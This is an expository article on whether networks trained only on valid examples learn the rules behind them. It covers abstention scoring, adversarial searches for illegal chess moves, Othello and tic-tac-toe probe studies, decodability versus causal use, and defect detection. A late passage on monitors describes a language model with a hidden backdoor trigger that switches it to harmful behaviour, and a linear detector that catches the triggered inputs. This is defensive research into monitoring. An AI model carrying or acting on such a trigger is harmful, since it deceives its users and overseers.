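Whether a model learns to abstain depends on how its answers are scored. If a correct answer earns one point and anything else earns none, a random guess at someone's birthday earns 1/365 of a point on average, while "I don't know" earns nothing. Kalai and colleagues prove that abstaining is never the best response under such scoring. Of the ten widely used benchmarks they examined, nine score this way, and the tenth gives abstentions at most partial credit. Scoring that gives no credit for abstaining does supply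 negative examples, but it counts honest abstentions among them.

"Why Language Models Hallucinate" proposes telling the model a confidence threshold t, then giving 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining, and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. If t = 0.9, the penalty is 9 points. A model that is 80 per cent sure should then abstain, because answering would score 0.8 − 0.2 × 9 = −1 point on average. A model that is 95 per cent sure should answer, because its average score would be 0.95 − 0.05 × 9 = 0.5. Abstaining when unsure is a general habit, so feedback on some people's birthdays could improve answers about other people's.

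The theorem on negative examples assumes that every possible string eventually gets a correct label, but real feedback covers only the prompts that developers and users supply. If a context appears in neither stage of training, the loss still has no term that corrects the model's output there. Feedback can directly fix a model's response to a contradictory input only if someone includes that kind of input and the specification determines what the response should be.

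## Chess models trained only on legal games

Chess is convenient for studying such errors because a short program can check whether any move is legal. In *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, Balogh and Jelasity (2026) trained networks on collections of legal games to predict the next move. They then searched for legal games in which the networks would reply with an illegal move.

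Let s be a sequence of moves from the start of the game, W(s) the set of legal next moves, and m(s) the move the model plays after s. The model is *sound* if m(s) belongs to W(s) for every legal sequence s that leaves at least one legal move. One illegal reply to a legal sequence is enough to show that a model is unsound, but no number of legal replies can prove that it is sound. A model can be sound without knowing every legal move, since it only has to play one of them each time. Kleinberg and Mullainathan's theorem on generating valid strings allows for a learner to become sound from legal games alone.

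### Why a high share of legal moves can mislead

The obvious test is to count how often a model's move is legal in games held back from training. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) uses a simple game to show that a program can do well on this test without learning anything about the state of the game. Players drop discs into seven columns, each 1,000 discs high, until the grid is full. A move is illegal only if the chosen column is already full, which is rare, so a program that picks columns at random makes a legal move in more than 99 per cent of states.

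In the main experiment, taxi rides take the place of games. The researchers turned a map of Manhattan, with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets, into sequences that each give an origin, a destination and a series of compass directions. They trained transformers, the type of network used in most language models, to predict the next direction. One model learned from the shortest routes, another from routes that were shortest after street lengths were randomly changed to imitate traffic, and a third from random walks through the city.

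All three models did very well on the usual tests. Nearly every turn they predicted was possible, and between 96 and 99 per cent of their routes between new pairs of places were valid. The first model's routes were the shortest possible in 97 per cent of cases. A probe could also identify the current intersection from each model's last layer in at least 91 per cent of cases.

Vafa and colleagues then added detours. At each step, with a fixed probability, they replaced the model's turn with a random legal one that still left a route to the destination. The table gives the percentage of routes that remained valid.

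| Training routes | No detours | 1% of turns | 10% of turns | 50% of turns | 75% of turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 99 | 69 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Shortest, with simulated traffic | 96 | 52 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Random walks | 99 | 99 | 100 | 97 | 74 |

Every detour was legal, so these failures came from valid inputs. The first model's training data contain only shortest routes, so they have no examples of how to continue after a driver leaves the shortest route, while random walks contain many.

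Even the model trained on random walks had not learned the map properly. If two different routes lead to the same intersection and have the same destination, they should allow the same continuations. The random-walk model treated such routes alike in only half of the situations tested, and the shortest-route model did so in a tenth. Vafa and colleagues also drew the map implied by the random-walk model's routes. It contained streets running in impossible directions and flyovers that don't exist. A map drawn from real routes corrupted at the same error rate was much closer to Manhattan, so random errors don't explain the model's mistakes.

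They found the same contrast in two existing models of the board game Othello. When detours replaced 10 per cent of the moves, the model trained on synthetic games still completed 97 per cent of games legally, while the model trained on championship games completed 5 per cent.

Comparing continuations depends on a threshold, because a network gives almost every move some probability. Vafa and colleagues counted a turn as allowed if its probability was above 1 per cent. With a threshold of one in a million, the random-walk model almost always treats equivalent routes alike, but it identifies only 11 per cent of the continuations that distinguish one situation from another. Balogh and Jelasity avoid the threshold by judging only the move the model plays.

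### The training games and objectives

Balogh and Jelasity trained 24 chess models, one for each combination of six game collections and four training objectives. All have the same design, that of the early language model GPT-2, with 12 layers and 86 million weights. Three collections contain random legal games, with 500,000, 2 million and 10 million games. The other three are curated:

- 500,000 high-quality games from a database called Millionbase
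- about 8 million games in which Stockfish, a chess program stronger than any human, played White against programs of varying strength
- about 16 million games between people on the public server Lichess.

They removed games longer than 150 moves, counting White's and Black's moves separately.

These models are usually trained to predict the move that was played. Suppose that strong players in a given position choose move A in 70 per cent of games and move B in 30 per cent. Move C is legal but loses the queen, and move D is illegal because it moves a bishop like a rook. Neither C nor D appears in the games, so training lowers the scores of both in the same way, and the loss does not distinguish a terrible move from an illegal one.

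Games between strong players contain few bad legal moves and no illegal ones, so a model trained on them has little reason to prefer the former to the latter. This may do no harm when a good move is available. But in a position that strong players would never reach, every legal move may resemble the bad moves that were rare in training. Random games have this problem less, because their players choose bad legal moves as readily as good ones, so only illegal moves are systematically missing.

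The second objective gives the model the full set of legal moves in each training position. The models write a move as a starting square followed by a destination, so "e2e4" moves a piece from e2 to e4. At the start of a game, White can move eight pawns and two knights, so the target gives each of those ten starting squares a probability of 1/10. After the starting square e2, the target gives e3 and e4 a probability of 1/2 each. Every other square has a target of 0, so this objective is equivalent to labelling every illegal option, but only in positions that occur in the training games.

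The remaining two objectives each add a probe to one of these. The probe reads the last layer and classifies each of the 64 squares as empty or as holding one of the six types of white piece or six types of black piece. Training the probe and the network together was meant to encourage the network to keep track of the board.

### Searching for legal games that force an illegal reply

To test a model, Balogh and Jelasity took 1,000 ten-move openings from its training games. From each opening, a program called the adversary played White against the model, which always chose its most probable move. The adversary could play only legal moves, and it won if the model replied with an illegal move or declared the game over too early.

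Checking every possible game would take far too long, so the adversary scores each of its legal moves and plays the highest-scoring one. M(b | s) is the probability that the model gives to move b after the sequence s, and sa is s followed by White's move a. The adversaries differ only in the score f(s, a).

The *illegal-move oracle* looks one move ahead:

f(s, a) = the largest value of M(b | sa) among all illegal replies b.

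Suppose White has three legal moves, and the model's most probable illegal reply to each has probability 0.02, 0.10 and 0.45, respectively. The oracle plays the third move. If the model gives some legal reply a probability of 0.50, the attack fails on this turn, and the oracle repeats the calculation on the next one. The oracle wins as soon as the model's most probable reply is illegal.

The *board-state oracle* tries to confuse the probe instead:

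f(s, a) = the probe's error in describing the board after sa.

If the model relied on the board that the probe reads, positions in which the probe is wrong should also produce illegal moves.

*Adversarial detours*, taken from Vafa and colleagues, use f(s, a) = −M(a | s). White plays the legal move that the model gives the lowest probability, which leads to unfamiliar positions but doesn't specifically target errors. One baseline plays random legal moves. Another uses f(s, a) = M(a | s), so White plays the legal move that the model gives the highest probability.

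The table compares four models trained with the standard objective. The first row gives the percentage of legal moves in ordinary held-out games, and the others give the percentage of the 1,000 games that each adversary won.

| | 500,000 random games | 2 million random games | 10 million random games | 16 million Lichess games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal moves in ordinary games | 96.34 | 99.14 | 99.86 | 99.85 |
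| Illegal-move oracle | 99.6 | 99.9 | 97.2 | about 39 |
| Board-state oracle | 88.6 | 77.9 | 54.1 | about 6 |
| Adversarial detours | 94.6 | 84.1 | 51.6 | about 7 |
| Random moves | 95.4 | 85.4 | 67.3 | 10.7 |
| Model's expected moves | 41.9 | 40.8 | 17.2 | 28.7 |

None of the 24 models is sound. The model trained on 10 million random games makes an illegal move about once in 700 moves of ordinary play. If its errors were independent, it would play 70 moves without an illegal one in about 91 per cent of games. But the illegal-move oracle beat it in 97.2 per cent of games.

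Adversarial detours did about as well as random moves. Moves to which the model assigns low probability lead to unfamiliar positions, but the model still replies legally in most of them. The illegal-move oracle finds more errors because it uses the rules and the model's probabilities to look for them directly. It takes 29 seconds per game against the 10-million-game model, compared with about one second for random moves. Its success rate does not estimate how often an ordinary opponent would see an illegal move.

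The oracle won some games by forcing an illegal move and others by forcing a false declaration that the game was over. Against the 10-million-game model, illegal moves decided 44.5 per cent of games and false endings 50.2 per cent. Every random game in that model's training data ends according to the rules, so it did not copy the false endings from its data. The Lichess model may have learned them from its data, although they are still errors under the rules. About 70 per cent of Lichess games end early, usually because somebody resigns, and the data mark this with the same symbol as checkmate. When White played the model's own expected moves, false endings accounted for 21.2 percentage points of the 28.7 per cent error rate.

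### More data, random games and all legal moves

Larger collections made the models more robust under every objective. For the random collections, the oracle's success rate hardly shows this because it starts so close to 100 per cent, but the length of the games shows it better. After the opening, games against the oracle lasted an average of 21 moves for the model trained on 500,000 games, 28 for 2 million and 52 for 10 million.

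The Lichess model looks much sounder by success rate than the model trained on 10 million random games, although their shares of legal moves are almost equal. This contradicts the pattern in the taxi and Othello experiments, where random data produced the more robust models. Balogh and Jelasity suspected that the Lichess model was steering games back to familiar positions. It gives most of its probability to a few good moves, and the test had started from openings in its training data.

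They therefore repeated the test after random legal openings that the model had not seen. The illegal-move oracle's success rate rose from about 39 per cent to 66.7 per cent after openings of 20 moves, 78.5 per cent after 40 and 86.4 per cent after 60. The success rate of random play by White also rose, from 10.7 to 49.5 per cent after the longest openings. Much of the model's apparent soundness therefore depended on a familiar start, although length and unfamiliarity increase together in this experiment, so it doesn't show how much each contributes.

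Short games probably helped the Lichess model too, by giving it fewer chances to make a mistake. Its games against random moves lasted only 50 moves on average after the opening, and it made an error in barely a tenth of them. Most of the others must have ended under the rules of chess, as one would expect when a model trained on sensible games plays an opponent that moves at random.

The same effect complicates the results for models trained on all legal moves, which look worse by success rate. Random moves beat the Lichess version in 91.4 per cent of games, although 99.98 per cent of its moves in ordinary games are legal. But its games lasted 132 moves after the opening, because it had learned to treat all legal moves alike and so did not favour those that would finish the game. For the 10-million-game collection, training on all legal moves raised the average length of a game against the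 illegal-move oracle from 52 to 81 moves, while the oracle's final success rate rose from 97.2 to 99.2 per cent. Balogh and Jelasity conclude from the longer games that this objective teaches the rules better.

Many of these models fail abruptly when a game passes 150 moves, the longest in the training data. GPT-2 learns a separate set of numbers for each place in a sequence, and training never adjusted those for later places. A game of 160 moves is therefore legal but outside the support, even if its position is simple. Balogh and Jelasity also trained 24 models of a newer design, LLaMA, which represents places in a sequence differently. Some of these could play legally beyond move 150, especially those trained on all legal moves. The LLaMA models were otherwise even less sound than the GPT-2 models, so the failures aren't specific to one design.

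The results also do not depend on the model always choosing its most probable move. When the models chose at random among their four most probable options for each part of a move, the adversaries' success rates were usually similar or higher. The illegal-move oracle's rate against the Lichess model was 65.4 per cent. Balogh and Jelasity have published all 48 networks and 24 of the probes in *chess-models*, so others can repeat the search or try a stronger one.

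### Does the model use the board that a probe can read?

If a model chooses moves using an internal representation of the board, it should make fewer mistakes when that representation is more accurate. For the 10-million-game model, a probe trained after the network's own training had ended correctly identified the contents of 95.5 per cent of squares. Many squares are empty, which inflates this figure. On squares that held a piece or where the probe reported one, it was right 88.1 per cent of the time.

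When Balogh and Jelasity trained the probe together with the network, both figures rose to 100.0 per cent, so the last layer held a practically perfect description of the board. The model still played illegal moves, and its play did not improve. The share of legal moves in ordinary games was 99.85 per cent, compared with 99.86 without joint training, and the illegal-move oracle won 97.6 per cent of games, compared with 97.2.

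The board-state oracle made the probe much less accurate, but it won fewer games against the 10-million-game model than random moves did. Balogh and Jelasity then checked whether each illegal move it provoked would have been legal on the board that the probe reported. If a mistaken picture of the board had caused the errors, most of the moves should have been legal there, but only 14.4 per cent were. In the other cases, the probe's description was accurate enough to rule out the move that the model played.

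Their third test compares gradients. The probe and the move prediction both start from the same 768 numbers in the last layer. For each, they calculated the direction in which a small change to those numbers would increase its error fastest. The two directions should overlap if the move prediction relies on the board as the probe reads it. The cosine distance between two directions is 0 if they coincide and 1 if they are at right angles. For each of the 24 models, the average distance over 10,000 games was between 0.966 and 1.000. An average near 1 could also arise if positive and negative overlaps cancelled out, so this result is weaker than the other two.

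Balogh and Jelasity conclude that the board states they extracted play no causal role in move prediction in most of the models. The evidence supports this for the board state that a linear probe finds in the last layer. It doesn't rule out that earlier layers compute the board in another form and use it. None of the three tests involves overwriting the board state inside the network to see whether the move changes, which would be the most direct intervention. Balogh and Jelasity cite earlier researchers who argued that the board state does play a causal role in Othello models.

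### Legal moves on unfamiliar boards

Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, reach a more favourable conclusion. They trained a transformer with 270 million weights on about 525 million chess positions, each labelled with Stockfish's top move. Before training, they removed every position that can arise only after a pawn has been promoted to another piece, such as a board with three white queens. They then tested the model on such positions and on others that normal chess cannot produce. The table shows the percentage of the model's moves that were legal and the percentage that matched Stockfish's top move.

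| Boards | Legal | Stockfish's first choice |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary test positions | 100 | 56.3 |
| Puzzles that require an earlier promotion | 99.6 | 67.7 |
| More pieces of one type than a game starts with | 97.2 | 30.5 |
| Two bishops of one side on the same colour | 97.6 | 30.6 |
| Chess960, which shuffles the pieces behind the pawns | 96.45 | 22.7 |
| 2 to 4 white rooks and 3 to 15 white knights | 90.2 | 2.0 |

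The model chose a legal move on nine out of ten boards crowded with knights, which it would not have done if it had only memorised common positions. Mészáros and colleagues take this as evidence that the model has learned rules for the pieces and can apply them in new combinations. Its ability to choose good moves transfers less well. On the boards with many knights, its moves almost never matched Stockfish's. In Horde, a variant in which White has 36 pawns and no king, the model came last in a tournament against deliberately weakened chess programs.

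The model made four illegal moves in the 1,000 puzzles with unfamiliar boards. Each time, it moved a pinned piece, which must stay where it is because moving it would expose its own king to attack. The moves followed the rules for how those pieces move, but ignored the pin. A pinned piece was on the board in 342 cases, and the model handled the other 338 correctly.

Part of the disagreement with Balogh and Jelasity comes from a difference in research questions. The puzzle positions come from real games and can arise in legal chess, so those four illegal moves would be enough to make the model unsound by the strict definition, even though a 99.6 per cent score is strong evidence of generalisation.

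The papers also count errors on different scales, so their results are closer than they look. Mészáros and colleagues judge one move per board, while the adversaries' success rates count whole games, which a single mistake is enough to lose. After the longest unfamiliar openings, random moves beat the Lichess model in 49.5 per cent of games. If we assume the model made 35 moves in each game, an error rate of about 1.9 per cent per move would produce that result. About 98 per cent of its moves would then be legal, close to what the other model achieves on most unfamiliar boards.

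The failure rate also depends on how the test positions are chosen. Mészáros and colleagues fixed or sampled their boards without regard to what the model would do on them, whereas the illegal-move oracle builds each game around the model's weaknesses. After the same 60-move openings, the Lichess model's failure rate was 49.5 per cent with random play and 86.4 per cent with the oracle.

The most important difference may be the input. Mészáros and colleagues give their model the board itself, including whose turn it is and which castling moves remain possible. The models in the adversarial study receive only the list of moves, so they have to work out where every piece stands before they can apply any rule. *Tracking World States with Language Models* (2025), which judges language models by the legal moves they predict, also found weaknesses in tracking positions over long sequences.

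Balogh and Jelasity sorted the models' errors into seven kinds. Two of these, moving a piece from an empty square and moving an opponent's piece, clearly indicate that the model has lost track of the board. In the most common kinds, the models tried to move pieces that were blocked or had to stay put, or made moves such as jumping over another piece or castling when the rules forbade it. A model could make these errors because it has misplaced a piece or because it has not learned the rule, so the errors alone don't show how many come from losing track of the board.

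The model that receives the board is also about three times as large and learned from Stockfish's choices, so the two studies differ in several ways. Neither study runs the illegal-move search on a model that receives the board. Doing so would separate mistakes about the rules from mistakes in keeping track of the game.

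## Illegal moves and impossible boards read from a model's activations

Balogh and Jelasity fed their chess models legal games and searched for illegal replies. In two studies from late 2026, researchers instead gave networks inputs that break the rules and looked for a trace of the violation in the activations. In one study, a network trained only on legal Othello games received a game that contained an illegal move. In the other, language models trained on legal tic-tac-toe positions received boards that no game can reach. Both inputs are inconsistent, since only the combination of moves or pieces is new.

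### The board inside Othello-GPT

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8×8 board that starts with four discs in the centre. A legal move puts a disc on an empty square so that a straight line of the opponent's discs lies between it and another of the player's own. The enclosed discs then change colour.

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer transformer, Othello-GPT, on 20 million random legal games of Othello. The network receives only the list of moves and predicts the next one. Its most probable move was illegal in 0.01 per cent of held-out positions. Memorised games cannot explain this low error rate, because a version trained on games with only three of the four possible opening moves still had an error rate of only 0.02 per cent.

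Li and colleagues then trained probes to read each square as black, white or empty. A probe with one hidden layer was wrong on 1.7 per cent of squares at the best layer, compared with about 26 per cent when applied to a network with random weights. Linear probes were wrong on at least 20 per cent. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) showed that the linear probes did badly because of the labels. When the discs were labelled by whether they belonged to the player to move or the opponent, a linear probe reached 99.6 per cent accuracy. The player to move changes almost every turn, so a direction that means "mine" corresponds to black on one turn and white on the next. A probe can therefore fail even when the information is present in a simple form.

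To find out whether the network uses this board, Li and colleagues altered its activations until the probe's output showed a different state for one square. They then compared the network's top predictions with the moves that would be legal on the altered board. The edit reduced the average number of errors per board, counting both missing and extra moves, from 2.68 to 0.12. The predictions also followed altered boards that legal play cannot reach, where the average fell from 2.59 to 0.06. Nanda and colleagues got a similar result by adding a single vector at each layer. By contrast, Balogh and Jelasity found little sign that their chess models used the board that a probe could read.

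Othello-GPT does not rely only on its internal board. From about the middle of the game, Nanda and colleagues often found the right moves in an earlier layer than the complete board, which suggests that the network also has shortcuts for crowded positions. Later analysis suggested that even the board comes from a "bag of heuristics", many local rules whose contributions add up. One neuron, for example, responds when a disc has just been played on A4 while B4 and C4 are occupied, and it pushes the internal board towards marking B4, C4 and D4 as the opponent's. The neuron does not respond to the same pattern elsewhere on the board. It also fires in some positions where those squares are not all the opponent's, and later layers have to correct the error.

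*Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (Yuan and Søgaard, 2025) found similar board features in seven language models trained on Othello, so the internal board isn't unique to one network.

### Three kinds of illegal move

Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026), in *From States to Dynamics*, asked whether Othello-GPT's activations also reveal that a move has broken the rules. They divided illegal moves into three kinds:

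- a disc on an occupied square
- a disc on an empty square where it encloses no line of discs
- a disc on a square that would be legal for the opponent, but not for the player to move.

The third kind also fails to enclose the right discs, but the researchers kept it separate because it concerns whose turn it is.

They trained linear probes on the network's 512 activations after its sixth layer, at the position of the move in question. For training data, they went through 800 games and, at each turn, replaced the move actually played with an illegal one, once for each available kind. The sequences for a given turn differed only in their last move, so a probe could not score well by recognising the stage of the game or the players' earlier choices.

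One probe separated legal from illegal moves and was trained on 27,743 examples of each. Another classified moves as legal or as one of the three violations, using only turns on which all three violations were possible. The researchers split the data by game, with 480 games for training, 160 for choosing settings and 160 for testing.

On the test games, the two-way probe had an accuracy of 89 per cent and an AUROC of 0.94. The four-way probe was right 78 per cent of the time, against 25 per cent for guessing. It did worst on moves to occupied squares, which is odd because they are the easiest violation to find in the input. The four central squares are occupied from the start and have no symbol in the network's vocabulary, so a move to an occupied square always repeats a move already in the list.

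The matched sequences still leave one shortcut the probe could use, because the substituted move goes to a different square from the legal one, and some squares are legal much more often than others at a given stage. A corner, for instance, cannot be legal in the first few moves. A probe that used only the square and the turn number would therefore do better than chance, and the AUROC of 0.94 doesn't show how much better the real probe does than that.

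These probes also need illegal moves as negative training examples, and the network's own training data contained none.

### A score based on step length

Cao and colleagues also designed a score that learns only from legal games. Let z_t be the activations at move t. The step length d_t is the distance between z_t and z_{t−1}, so it measures how far the activations move when the network reads one more move. Step lengths vary over a game, so the researchers calculated the mean μ_t and the standard deviation σ_t at each move number in legal games. They then defined

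g_t = −(d_t − μ_t)/σ_t,

which is positive when a step is shorter than usual. The final score compares four steps from the suspected move onwards with the four before it:

S_t = √2 × (mean of g_t, g_{t+1}, g_{t+2}, g_{t+3} − mean of g_{t−4}, g_{t−3}, g_{t−2}, g_{t−1}).

If the eight values were independent with a standard deviation of 1, the factor √2 would give S_t a standard deviation of 1 too.

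Suppose steps at this stage have a usual length of 20 and a standard deviation of 2. If the four steps before a move all have length 20, their mean g is 0. If the next four have lengths 19, 18, 19 and 20, their g values are 0.5, 1, 0.5 and 0, with a mean of 0.5. The score is then 0.71.

The test used 500 games, each with one move replaced. The score separated illegal from legal replacements with an AUROC of 0.68. The AUROC was highest, at 0.76, for discs placed on empty squares without enclosing anything, and only 0.60 for discs placed on occupied squares. The researchers then measured step lengths between the feature values of sparse autoencoders instead of between raw activations. The best of the eight designs they tried, a "gated" autoencoder, raised the AUROC to 0.75.

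| Detector | Learns from labelled illegal moves | Needs later moves | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | yes | no | 0.94 |
| Step length, raw activations | no | yes | 0.68 |
| Step length, best autoencoder | only to choose the autoencoder | yes | 0.75 |

The last figure is probably somewhat optimistic, because the researchers ranked the eight autoencoders on the same 500 games that give the result.

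An AUROC of 0.68 is too low for a practical alarm. At the threshold that best balanced the two kinds of mistake, the score detected 66 per cent of the illegal moves and wrongly flagged 32 per cent of the legal positions. If ten of a thousand moves were illegal, these rates would give about seven correct alarms and more than three hundred false ones.

The score also can't be calculated until three more moves have followed, because its formula includes g_{t+3}. It could help someone search a finished game for illegal moves, but it couldn't help them stop an illegal move when it arrives.

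Those later moves also make the result harder to interpret. After replacing one move, the researchers kept the original later moves, which the players had chosen for a different board. Legal replacements had the same problem, and comparing two of them gave an AUROC close to 0.5, so an awkward continuation alone does not raise the score. But an illegal replacement may fit the later moves even worse than a legal one does, in which case part of the signal could come from the poor fit instead of the violation.

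In a related experiment, the network generated its own continuations. More than eight moves after the replacement, its activations were about equally far from those of the original game whether the replacement move was legal or illegal.

A simpler detector could use Othello-GPT's own predictions, flagging any move to which the network gave almost no probability just before it was played. When Cao and colleagues had the network generate 1,000 games by sampling moves according to its probabilities, 885 contained no illegal move, which implies that illegal moves together received only about 0.2 per cent of the probability on an average turn. This detector would need neither a probe nor later moves, and it would probably do better than 0.68. The researchers compared step length with the size of the activation vector and the angle between successive steps, but not with this probability.

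Low probability is a good sign of illegality here because the training games are random. After training on championship games, bad legal moves would be improbable too, as with the chess models trained on strong play. The same objection applies to step length. The experiment doesn't separate a response to illegal moves from a response to unfamiliar ones. Testing the score on the championship version of Othello-GPT, with bad legal moves as the comparison, would help separate them.

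### Tic-tac-toe boards that no game can reach

In *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?*, Nagar and Tan (2026) used reinforcement learning to train three small language models, with between 0.5 and 1.5 billion weights, to play tic-tac-toe. They rewarded the models for choosing a legal move, choosing the right move and writing the answer in the required format. All the training boards were positions that can occur in a game.

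Training the largest model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, raised the share of its answers that were legal moves from 12 per cent to 100 per cent when the board was described in words. When the board was drawn with text characters, the trained model reached only 66 per cent, so its skill depended partly on how the prompt presented the position.

There are 3⁹ = 19,683 ways to fill nine squares with X, O or nothing, but only 5,478 of them can arise in play. Nagar and Tan selected 5,000 unreachable boards and trained linear probes to separate them from reachable ones, using the activations at the last token of the prompt. The AUROC was 1.00 at every layer the researchers examined. Yet the models still proposed ordinary moves on the unreachable boards, as they did on reachable ones.

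As a check, the researchers shuffled the labels 999 times and trained a new probe each time. None of these probes had an AUROC above 0.56, so the original probe did not succeed merely because it could fit any labels. But the check doesn't show which difference between the boards the probe uses. Nagar and Tan note that the separation partly reflects the number of pieces. X moves first, so a reachable board has either as many X's as O's or one more X. A board with four X's and one O is therefore impossible, however they are arranged.

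Piece counts alone identify most impossible boards. Of the 19,683 boards, 6,046 have possible numbers of X's and O's, and 5,478 of these are reachable. That leaves only 568 impossible boards with possible counts, such as one with three X's across the top row and three O's across the bottom. This board cannot occur because the game would have ended when one player completed a row. If the 5,000 impossible test boards are all different, at least 4,432 of them, or 89 per cent, have impossible counts. A program that only counted pieces would flag all of those and give the rest the same score as the reachable boards, for an AUROC of at least 0.94.

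So the probe could get most of the way to 1.00 without any information about when a game ends. It might also read more than the counts of X's and O's, but the published figure isn't enough to tell. A better test would compare only the 568 impossible boards that have valid counts with reachable boards that have the same counts.

Hewitt and Liang's *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019) offers another way to account for such cues. A control task gives the inputs random labels, and a probe's *selectivity* is its advantage on the real labels over the random ones. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) adapts the idea to probes that predict whether an intermediate state in a language model's reasoning will lead to a correct answer. Earlier states lead to correct answers more often, so a probe can do well by reading only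 a state's position. One of the paper's controls therefore shuffles the real labels among states at the same position, which preserves the link between position and success but breaks any other. On average, the real probes' AUROC was still higher than the control's, by 0.28 in one model and 0.26 in another.

For tic-tac-toe, the equivalent control would shuffle the labels "reachable" and "impossible" among boards with the same numbers of pieces. Boards with impossible piece counts would all keep the label "impossible", so a control probe that could read the counts would still have an AUROC of about 0.94 or more. The real probe's advantage would then be at most 0.06. For Othello, the control could shuffle the labels "legal" and "illegal" among moves to the same square on the same turn, to remove the shortcut described earlier.

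The probe already had an AUROC of 1.00 on the language model before reinforcement learning on reachable boards began, so that training didn't create the separation either. The result is therefore weak evidence about whether the model learned the rules of the game from legal positions.

Nagar and Tan point out that training rewarded the models for legal continuations and did not require them to flag impossible boards. Proposing a move on such a board would therefore be an error only under a specification that required the model to reject it. Nagar and Tan present the result as an illustration of a gap between a model's activations and its behaviour, not as evidence that the model has learned the rules behind reachable boards.

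### Decodable information and used information

Information is *decodable* if a probe can read it from the activations, and *used* if the model's output depends on it. A probe can read the board from Othello-GPT's activations, and editing it there changes the predicted moves, so the board is both decodable and used. In the tic-tac-toe models, the difference between reachable and impossible boards is decodable, but there is no sign in the ordinary moves that the models use it.

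However, ordinary moves are only weak evidence that the models don't use the difference. A model might choose a different square because the board is impossible, and the new move could look just as ordinary. Only an intervention can show whether the models use the difference.

Nagar and Tan made 100 pairs of boards that differed in the position of one opposing piece and had different best moves. While the model processed one board, they replaced its activations at the answer position with those from the other, a technique called *activation patching*. After patching at layer 25 of 28, the model chose the other board's best move in 66 of the 100 pairs, compared with 10 without patching. When the activations came from an unrelated board, the model chose that board's best move in only 12 cases. Patching at layers 13, 17 or 21 did not change the model's behaviour, so the information that determined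 the move reached the answer position only in the late layers.

The result was different for whose turn it is. A probe could read this perfectly from the middle layer (AUROC 1.00), but when the researchers pushed the activations along the direction that separates X's turns from O's, the model never switched from one player's moves to the other's. This was true at all six layers and every strength they tried, although very large pushes in random directions did disrupt the answers. That direction alone therefore doesn't determine which player's move the model gives, but the model may still represent the turn in some other way that affects its answer.

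Neither intervention targeted the difference between reachable and impossible boards. A direct test could start with a reachable and an impossible board that are as similar as possible. Researchers would transfer only the part of the activations that the legality probe reads, then compare the model's move probabilities before and after. Transferring random parts of the same size would show how much change to expect from any disturbance. Similarly, researchers could remove the trace of an illegal move from Othello-GPT's activations and see whether its next predictions change. Cao and colleagues leave such causal tests to future work.

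To test whether a model needs some information, researchers usually delete the direction that a probe has found and check whether the model's performance falls. But this can leave the information in place. Jiang (2026), in *Refit the Probe*, deleted the direction in networks trained to track simple states, such as how many brackets are open, and then trained a new probe on what remained. In one network, the original probe was 98.7 per cent accurate and the new one 98.8 per cent. The information was still there, so the experiment couldn't show whether the network needed it.

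The valve model from the beginning has the same redundancy. On consistent readings, the products 0.2·s1 and 0.4·s2 both indicate whether the valve is open. Deleting either one leaves every label correct, but deleting both reduces the output to zero, so testing each deletion separately could wrongly suggest that the model needs neither.

Jiang therefore recommends deleting one direction after another until no linear probe does better than chance. Because deleting many directions can damage a network whatever they contain, he compares the effect with deleting the same number of random directions. In two pretrained models, removing the readable information reduced task accuracy by 71 and 89 per cent, while removing random directions reduced it by less than 3 per cent. This method still removes only what a linear probe can find. Barez and colleagues add that imperfect removal can damage other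 information, so a fall in performance is ambiguous.

In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) compared the features a probe relies on with those that affect a larger language model's answers. They gave Gemma-2-9B factual statements and told it to answer "true" or "false" incorrectly. They used a sparse autoencoder to find the features that a probe relied on most to read whether a statement is true. They also ranked features by how strongly the model's answer responded to small changes in them. Only 12 features appeared in the top 100 of both lists.

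Removing features that ranked as important to both the probe and the model's answer changed between 13 and 27 per cent of the answers, depending on how many the researchers removed. Removing features important only to the probe changed 6 per cent, and removing random ones changed 1 per cent. Over five repetitions with resampled data, the averages were 10.5, 5.9 and 1.0 per cent, a smaller difference between the first two groups. The researchers had chosen the shared features partly for their effect on the answer, so some difference was to be expected. Still, the features that matter most to a probe can be a poor guide to those that matter most to the model.

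A monitor outside the model may need only information that can be decoded from the model's activations. Barez and colleagues describe a language model with a hidden trigger that switches it to harmful behaviour. A simple linear detector identified the triggered inputs with an AUROC above 0.99, although the examples used to build it contained neither the trigger nor the harmful behaviour. Similarly, a probe could reject an illegal Othello move even if the network would have continued the game as usual, and a probe can warn of a robot's failures even if the robot's policy does not use the warning.

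Such a monitor has to work on violations unlike those in its training data. The Othello probes were trained and tested on the same three kinds of illegal move. Training a probe on two kinds and testing it on the third would show whether it detects illegal moves in general or only the kinds in its training data.

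## Defect inspection trained only on good products

Factories have few photographs of defective products, and the next defect may look unlike any earlier one. Engineers therefore often train inspection systems on good products alone. Good examples alone don't determine which products to reject, so many of these systems measure the distance between a product's photograph and those of good products, and treat the product as suspicious if the distance is large.

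In *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024) examined what such detectors respond to. They used MVTec-AD, a public collection of photographs of 15 kinds of object and material. Its training images show no defects, while its test images show products with and without them. The paper later appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, but the figures below come from the preprint.

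### Scoring a product by its distance to good ones

Their main detector, D2Neighbors, works on photographs reduced to 224 × 224 pixels with three colour values each, or 150,528 numbers between −1 and 1. Let x be a new image, u_1 to u_N the training images, and d_j the squared distance ‖x − u_j‖², which is the sum of the squared differences between corresponding numbers. The anomaly score is

o(x) = −(1/γ) · log[(1/N) · Σ_j exp(−γ·d_j)].

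This is a soft minimum, an average that gives most weight to the smallest distances. If two training images are at squared distances 4 and 10, and γ = 0.5, the score is 5.3, while the ordinary average is 7. A larger γ would bring the score closer to 4.

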